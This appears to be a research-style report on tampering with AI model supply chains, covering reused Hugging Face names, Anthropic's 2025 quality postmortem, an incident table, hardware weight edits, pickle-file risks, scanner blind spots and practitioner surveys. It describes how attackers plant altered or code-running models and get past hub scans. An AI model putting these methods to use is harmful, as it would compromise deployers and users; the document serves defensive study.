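If the original model is gone, programs that request it fail, and somebody is likely to investigate. A model that has moved to a new owner is more dangerous because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so programs that use the old address keep working after the old account disappears. If an attacker then registers the old name, the redirection stops and those programs start to receive the attacker's model, with no interruption visible to their users.

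Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which both let customers deploy models from Hugging Face. They registered abandoned names from the services' catalogues and uploaded models containing code that connected back to their machines. When they deployed those models, the code gave them access to the environment running each one. On Vertex AI this was a container with limited reach, while on Azure they had the permissions of the endpoint serving the model. They later removed the malicious code and report no real victims.

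They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could claim. They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google has since scanned daily for abandoned models and blocked their deployment. Other users can protect themselves by "pinning" a model, or requesting an exact version from its history as well as its name. An impostor's repository would not contain that version, so the download should fail.

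### An innocent fault that lasted for weeks

In August and September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models got worse answers because of three faults in the company's own systems, not tampering, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). The case is useful because it includes dates and percentages that companies seldom publish, and shows how long a change in output can go unexplained even when users are complaining.

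The first fault began on 5 August and at first sent about 0.8% of requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread work across its servers made many more requests go to the wrong place. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and needed about two more weeks to roll it out everywhere.

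The second fault was a server misconfiguration on 25 August that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic reversed it on 2 September.

The third bug came from a rewrite of the code that selects each next token. (Anthropic dates this to 25 August in one place and 26 August in another.) Engineers had removed an old workaround because they believed they had fixed the problem behind it. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault that sometimes made the system overlook the most probable token. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the fault could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on.

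Users began complaining in early August, but their reports looked like the usual complaints until late in the month, when Anthropic opened an investigation. On 12 September it announced in *Model output quality* (2025), an entry in its public incident log, that it had found the root causes.

Anthropic's tests had missed the problem. The company says the tests were too noisy, and that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, which hides the damage. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

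A daily test could have caught the first fault at the end of August but probably not at the beginning. Suppose Anthropic had sent 500 coding tasks to the live service every day, as in the earlier example, and the model normally scored 96%. Initially, with 0.8% of requests going to the wrong servers, about four tasks would have been affected. Even if all four had failed, the score would have dropped by less than one percentage point, well within the usual variation. At the peak of 16%, about 80 tasks would have been affected, and if a quarter of those had failed as a result, the score would have fallen by about four points.

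In practice, the problems were spread less evenly than this, because once a user had reached a wrong server, later messages in the conversation tended to go there too. One customer could therefore have problems all week while another noticed none, and a test program could also miss the wrong servers. Testing each group of servers separately would have been more reliable. Anthropic has since said that it will run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

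The change log could also have misled investigators. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day a routine change spread a fault that was already more than three weeks old. Anyone who looked for a cause just before the jump would have found that change. A team investigating suspected tampering could likewise blame the engineer who made the latest change for something an intruder did the previous month.

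An attacker trying to degrade a model could have targeted a similarly small share of requests. The complaints and test scores would have looked much the same, and investigators might not have been able to tell the two cases apart until they found the altered component and checked who had changed it.

### The cases side by side

| Case | What changed | How long it stood | Who noticed, and how | Check that could have caught it | How firm the evidence is |
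|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 2024 | Training tasks, allegedly through altered code | Allegedly during June and July | Apparently its own engineers, because training was disrupted | Tighter permissions; matching code changes to approved requests | Company confirmed interference; dates and motive are allegations |
| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | Allegedly training data | Less than a month in the released model | Figueroa and Pliny, when a prompt worked offline | Filtering for jailbreaks; records of data sources | Untested inference |
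| Grok, 2025 | System prompt only | Less than two days | Users, from off-topic replies | Comparing the live prompt with an approved hash | Company confirmed the change; no outside verification |
| PoisonGPT, 2023 | One fact in a copied model | Unclear; disabled after its makers announced it | No independent discovery reported | Comparing hashes with the original | Documented demonstration |
| Leaked tokens, 2023 | Only a new test repository | Length of exposure unknown | A researcher, by searching public code | Scanning for tokens; signing with a separate key | Documented exposure; no known misuse |
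| Reused names, 2025 | Researchers' own models at abandoned addresses | Length of exposure unknown | Researchers, by looking for deleted accounts | Pinning an exact version | Documented demonstration; no known victims |
| Anthropic, 2025 (no tampering) | Routing, server settings and token selection | About a month for the longest fault, more on some platforms | Users, from poor answers | Testing each group of live servers | Detailed company account |

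In the two confirmed cases, the change caused problems that people could see without knowing a trigger. Neither company has reported a hidden backdoor, and the table lists no case in which an outsider planted a backdoor in a commercial model and a defender later found it.

### No confirmed case from 2026

News coverage up to early October 2026 includes no confirmed case from that year of anyone altering a production model's weights or training data, though such coverage could easily miss an incident recorded only in a court file or a regulator's correspondence. The July intrusion at Hugging Face exposed internal datasets and credentials, as ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'* reports, but the company found no evidence that the agents had altered public models.

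Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* describes an experiment in which engineers at the security company Eclypsium changed a model's weights in the memory of an Nvidia computing platform. In response to a user with chest pain, the altered model generated advice to stay at home. In another test, the change greatly increased a model's estimated probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

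The attack took less than a minute, but the attacker first needed network access to one of two management components, and certain security settings had to be off. Nvidia said strong memory protections can block the attack. Checking hashes of the files on disk would not detect such a change. There is no sign that a criminal or a government has used the attack.

### Why so few cases prove so little

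A case of tampering becomes public only if somebody detects it and somebody then discloses it. If q is the chance of both happening for a single attack, and attacks are independent, the chance that N attacks produce no public report at all is:

(1 − q)ᴺ

The table uses invented values for the two chances. The last column gives the number of attacks at which there would still be about a 5% chance of no reports at all.

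| Chance of detection | Chance of disclosure once detected | Combined chance, q | Attacks that could leave no public report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | about 10 |
| 20% | 25% | 5% | about 58 |
| 5% | 20% | 1% | about 300 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.1% | about 3,000 |

A year without a confirmed case is consistent with no attacks or with thousands. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, and the answer probably differs between kinds of attack. Companies are likely to notice a broken training run, but they may have almost no chance of noticing a backdoor with a random trigger.

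None of this is evidence that secret attacks are common. The lack of reports is not evidence of hidden attacks either, because the record would look similar if there were no attacks.

Companies also disclose incidents selectively. ByteDance dismissed its intern in August but didn't speak publicly until October, when the story was already circulating. xAI explained itself after a day of public ridicule. Other companies have probably found smaller incidents and dealt with them internally without disclosing them. Banerjee and Aarne propose a centre where AI developers and US security agencies would share information about threats. Its members could learn about some of those incidents, but it can't help with attacks that nobody has detected.

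The public record can also overstate the problem. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes Vice's article on PoisonGPT, so anyone who counts entries without reading them might mistake a publicity exercise for an attack. Many of the most prominent warnings come from companies that sell protection. When a chatbot's output embarrasses its owner, the owner is more comfortable blaming an "unauthorised modification" than a bad decision by management. The modification may be real, as it may well have been with Grok, but outsiders should want to check the claim against the change log.

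Red-team exercises can give a company a rough estimate of how many unauthorised changes it misses. If the red team makes 20 harmless unauthorised changes and the defenders find five, they are catching roughly a quarter of changes of that kind. One real discovery would then suggest that they had missed about three others.

Anyone who saved hashes of Llama 2, Bloom or Pythia before the tokens leaked could still check for changes by comparing them with hashes of the same versions on Hugging Face today.

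## Surveys and measurements of what organisations check

Reported attacks are too rare to show how well organisations protect their models. Researchers can more easily measure everyday habits, by counting files on public model hubs and searching public code for the checks that developers run. Surveys and interviews record what practitioners say they know and worry about.

### How many models carry a signature

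Pearcy (2025) reports in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains* that NVIDIA signs all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue and that Google was testing signing on its Kaggle hub. The article comes from HiddenLayer, which helped develop the signing standard and sells a model scanner.

Searches of the research literature turn up no count of signed models across public hubs as a whole. Producing one would be fairly easy. A researcher could take a random sample of 1,000 popular repositories, look for a signature file in each, and check whether it verifies against the real publisher's identity. Counting signature files without verifying them would overstate the protection. The measured share would be within about three percentage points of the true share for popular repositories.

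Signing rates in ordinary software are a rough comparison for signing rates among models. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) examined 5.87 billion public code commits (saved changes to a program) and found signatures on 17.59%. The share of signed models is probably lower, because programmers have had signing tools for much longer than model publishers, but it could rise quickly if a few large publishers signed automatically.

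The gap between AI models and other software is wider for rebuilding a file to check where it came from. Liu and Tsai found that none of 198 popular quantised-model repositories recorded everything a checker needs to do this. By comparison, they note that independent rebuilds exactly reproduce over 96% of the packages in one version of Debian, a Linux operating system.

### Files that can run code

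Python's pickle format stores a model as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. These instructions can run almost any function on the user's computer, so opening a malicious file can start a program of the attacker's choice. Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022, prevents this attack by storing only the weights, but an attacker can still change them.

In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) found that 44.9% of 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained pickle files in March 2025. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found a lower share, 9.3%, among 10,023 repositories with more than 1,000 monthly downloads.

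The two samples are not directly comparable. Qin and colleagues counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, while Kellas and colleagues included older ones, whose publishers often keep a pickle file after adding a safetensors copy. The methods also differed. Kellas and colleagues relied on file extensions, which can mislead. Qin and colleagues tested 1,266 suspected pickle files for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result and found that 580 did not need pickle. Qin and colleagues' figure of 9.3% is good evidence that most publishers of new, popular models now avoid pickle, but it doesn't show that the older files have been removed.

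*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million Hugging Face models, reports that only 6.6% of those released with weights use safetensors. This figure is hard to reconcile with either count, even allowing for the many unpopular models, so it is worth checking how the study identified the format before quoting it.

PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has a restricted loader that accepts only a short list of functions and has been the default since late 2024. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 219 (15.4%) contained a model the loader would reject. Users of those models have to extend the list or turn off the protection. The flair language library turns off the protection for its users.

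Avoiding pickle doesn't rule out hostile code, because some models come with their own Python programs. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found such programs in 36,697 of 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories. The programs run only if the user enables a setting called "trust_remote_code". In online discussions, the researchers found many users who thought this setting only let the software read descriptive information about the model.

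None of these studies reports the share of models that cannot run any code when loaded. To measure it, a researcher would have to follow the publisher's instructions to load each model in a sample on an isolated machine, and record whether the model ran anything beyond the standard library.

### What the hubs' scans cover

Siddiq and colleagues compared the safeguards that five hubs had documented by October 2025.

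| Hub | Repositories | Share with custom code | Checks on uploaded models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 1.74% | Automatic scans for malware, unsafe pickle files and leaked passwords |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 3.20% | No automatic scan documented |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 4.65% | No automatic scan documented |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 100% | No automatic scan documented |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 100% | Maintainers review each contribution |

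Hugging Face combines its own scans with those of two security companies, Protect AI and JFrog. The scans search mainly for hostile code, though Protect AI also has a category for backdoors built into a model's structure. They don't establish whether someone has altered the behaviour stored in the weights. The PoisonGPT edit, for instance, changed a fact stored in the model and added no hostile code for a malware scan to find.

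Even for hostile code, Hugging Face's labels need careful reading. Of the 8,859 pickle files in Qin and colleagues' sample that had a Hugging Face result, 5,840 were labelled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Users have to judge the "caution" files, about a third of the total, for themselves. Qin and colleagues count all 21 "unsafe" files as false alarms.

They also report that PickleScan, one of Hugging Face's scanners, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files (25.1%). That rate may not apply to pickle files in general, because the 706 appear to consist of the 21 "unsafe" files and 685 others for which Hugging Face had no result.

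False alarms are common because scanners usually judge a file by the names of the functions it calls, and a function that attackers misuse may also be needed to load a harmless model. Qin and colleagues' scanner also examines how the file uses each function. On a test set they assembled, it caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged about 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. If one in 1,000 of the 9,544 pickle files they sampled from Hugging Face were malicious, a scanner with those rates would raise about ten real alerts and 67 false ones.

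A file can also get a "safe" label without being checked, if no scanner supports its format. For *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) uploaded two working attacks to Hugging Face, with its permission, in the Skops format, which none of the scanners supported. Hugging Face labelled both files "Safe".

PickleScan and similar scanners rarely cover the Python programs that accompany some models. Siddiq and colleagues ran four of these scanners, including PickleScan, on the repositories they had collected. The scanners flagged nothing in the code that runs during loading, because they mainly inspect model files. Bandit, a general code checker, flagged something in 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code. But 78% of its warnings concerned an ordinary programming statement that is seldom dangerous, so this figure is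 a poor measure of how many repositories are unsafe.

### Checks before loading

OpenSSF recommends checking signatures at upload, deployment and reuse. The available evidence on what developers do comes mostly from public code.

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, started with 16,977 models that Protect AI had flagged as unsafe. They found the names of 3,757 of these models in public code across 5,040 GitHub repositories. For 1,156 Python files, they traced how the code passed a model's name along until it downloaded or loaded the model, then extracted the recurring patterns. No recurring pattern included a hash comparison or a provenance check. When programs tested a condition before loading a model, it was usually a practical one, such as whether the computer already had a copy.

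They then examined the models flagged for unsafe files more closely and found 533 places where a program loaded one of these models unsafely. In 272 of these places, the loading function had no relevant safeguard, and in the other 261, the developer had left an available safeguard off.

This is strong evidence that checking isn't routine in open-source projects that use flagged models, but weaker evidence about everyone else. Careful developers may avoid flagged models, and a check that only a few people write would not show up as a recurring pattern. A company may also verify a model once, when copying it to internal storage, and that check would not appear in the program that loads the model. Some flags may be false alarms, and the most-mentioned flagged model is one that Hugging Face made for testing software.

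Default settings probably explain much of the result. Nguyen and colleagues note that Hugging Face's library for downloading datasets doesn't verify the checksums of downloaded files unless the developer turns this on.

An auditor could directly measure how often companies check models for tampering. With permission, the auditor would change one bit in a copy of an approved model, submit the copy for deployment at each of 100 companies, and count how many companies' systems reject it.

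### What practitioners report

Kumar and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the usual starting point on this subject. The organisations feared poisoning more than any other attack, but most lacked adequate tools to prevent, detect or respond to attacks on their models. Grosse and colleagues (2022) later surveyed practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* and found that some had encountered poisoning or evasion, in which an attacker crafts an input to fool a finished model. Both studies predate the rapid spread of chatbots, so they are more useful as history than as a description of companies today.

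More recent work is limited. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, recruiting them through a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a university alumni board. Respondents with security training or experience tended to worry more about attacks on AI, but the researchers found no such link for a machine-learning background.

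Twelve people are too few to support that contrast. If background made no difference, chance alone would produce a link as strong as the one for security work about 3.5% of the time, and a link as strong as the one for machine-learning work 5.6% of the time. These results fall on opposite sides of the conventional 5% threshold, but a different answer from one or two people could have put them on the same side.

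Kakkad and colleagues also cite Mink and colleagues, who interviewed 21 people and identified lack of exposure to these attacks and to the relevant tools as a main obstacle. At an industry meeting described in *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025), one participant said that verifying that a downloaded model is genuine and unaltered was an open problem. OpenSSF released its signing tool in April 2025, but it helps only with signed models.

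Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people, mostly machine-learning specialists, who had loaded or shared models. They recruited through social media and personal contacts, so the percentages may not hold for the wider profession. They hid the study's security focus to avoid prompting participants to mention security. Thirty-nine respondents (73.6%) said that using a hub with security scanners would make them more comfortable loading shared models.

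The researchers also showed respondents two versions of a short program that loads a model with Keras, another machine-learning library. Of the 53 respondents, 44 worried that the model might run hostile code when a setting called "safe_mode" was off, but only eight worried when it was on. The researchers had found several flaws that let an attacker bypass this setting, and Keras's developers have since fixed them. Reassuring names and labels seem to reduce worry more than the protection justifies.

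### Why surveys can't count undetected poisoning

Like the public record of attacks, a survey can count only the poisoning that somebody noticed. The share of organisations that report it is:

reported share = a × d + (1 − a) × f

Here a is the share of organisations that attackers have poisoned, d is the chance that a poisoned organisation notices, and f is the share of unpoisoned organisations that wrongly believe they were poisoned.

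Suppose a survey covers 200 companies and nobody reports poisoning by mistake. If 10% of the companies are victims of poisoning and 5% of the victims notice, the survey will produce one report on average. It will also produce one if 1% are victims and half of them notice. The two cases can't be told apart from the number of reports, although the first has ten times as many victims. If just 1% of the unaffected companies mistake an ordinary fault for poisoning, they will add about two false reports to the one real report.

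Surveys by security vendors have the same problem, and the sponsor also benefits from an alarming answer. To judge one, a reader needs to know the sponsor, the number of respondents, how the vendor recruited them and the exact question. A "yes" to "Have you had an AI security incident?" could refer to a stolen password, an offensive chatbot reply or a poisoned dataset. The question "Does your deployment system reject a model whose hash has changed?" is much more useful because the respondent can look up the answer.

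Digregorio and colleagues cite a Hugging Face report that the security vendor Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions by April 2025 and found 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. These are scanner warnings, and the total doesn't show how many of them investigators confirmed as attacks.

### Who is expected to check

Nguyen and colleagues describe a mismatch in who takes responsibility for checking models. Developers of loading libraries make many safeguards optional, and application developers rely on the libraries' default settings. Hubs display warnings on a model's page, but programs that download the model automatically don't show them. Each group can reasonably assume that another has done the checking.

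The same thing can happen inside a company if the security team knows about the threat but machine-learning engineers choose and load the models. Kakkad and colleagues' results may reflect such a split, but these studies don't reliably measure how many companies have put one team in charge of checking models, or have an incident plan that covers an altered model. Researchers could ask survey respondents to show the plan and say when they last practised it, since respondents can easily claim to have one.

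Job descriptions and certification syllabuses can show what employers and examiners ask of AI security specialists, but not what those specialists can do. To test that more directly, researchers could give security staff, machine-learning engineers and mixed teams the same clean and altered models, along with the logs and manifests, and compare how many models each group sorts correctly.
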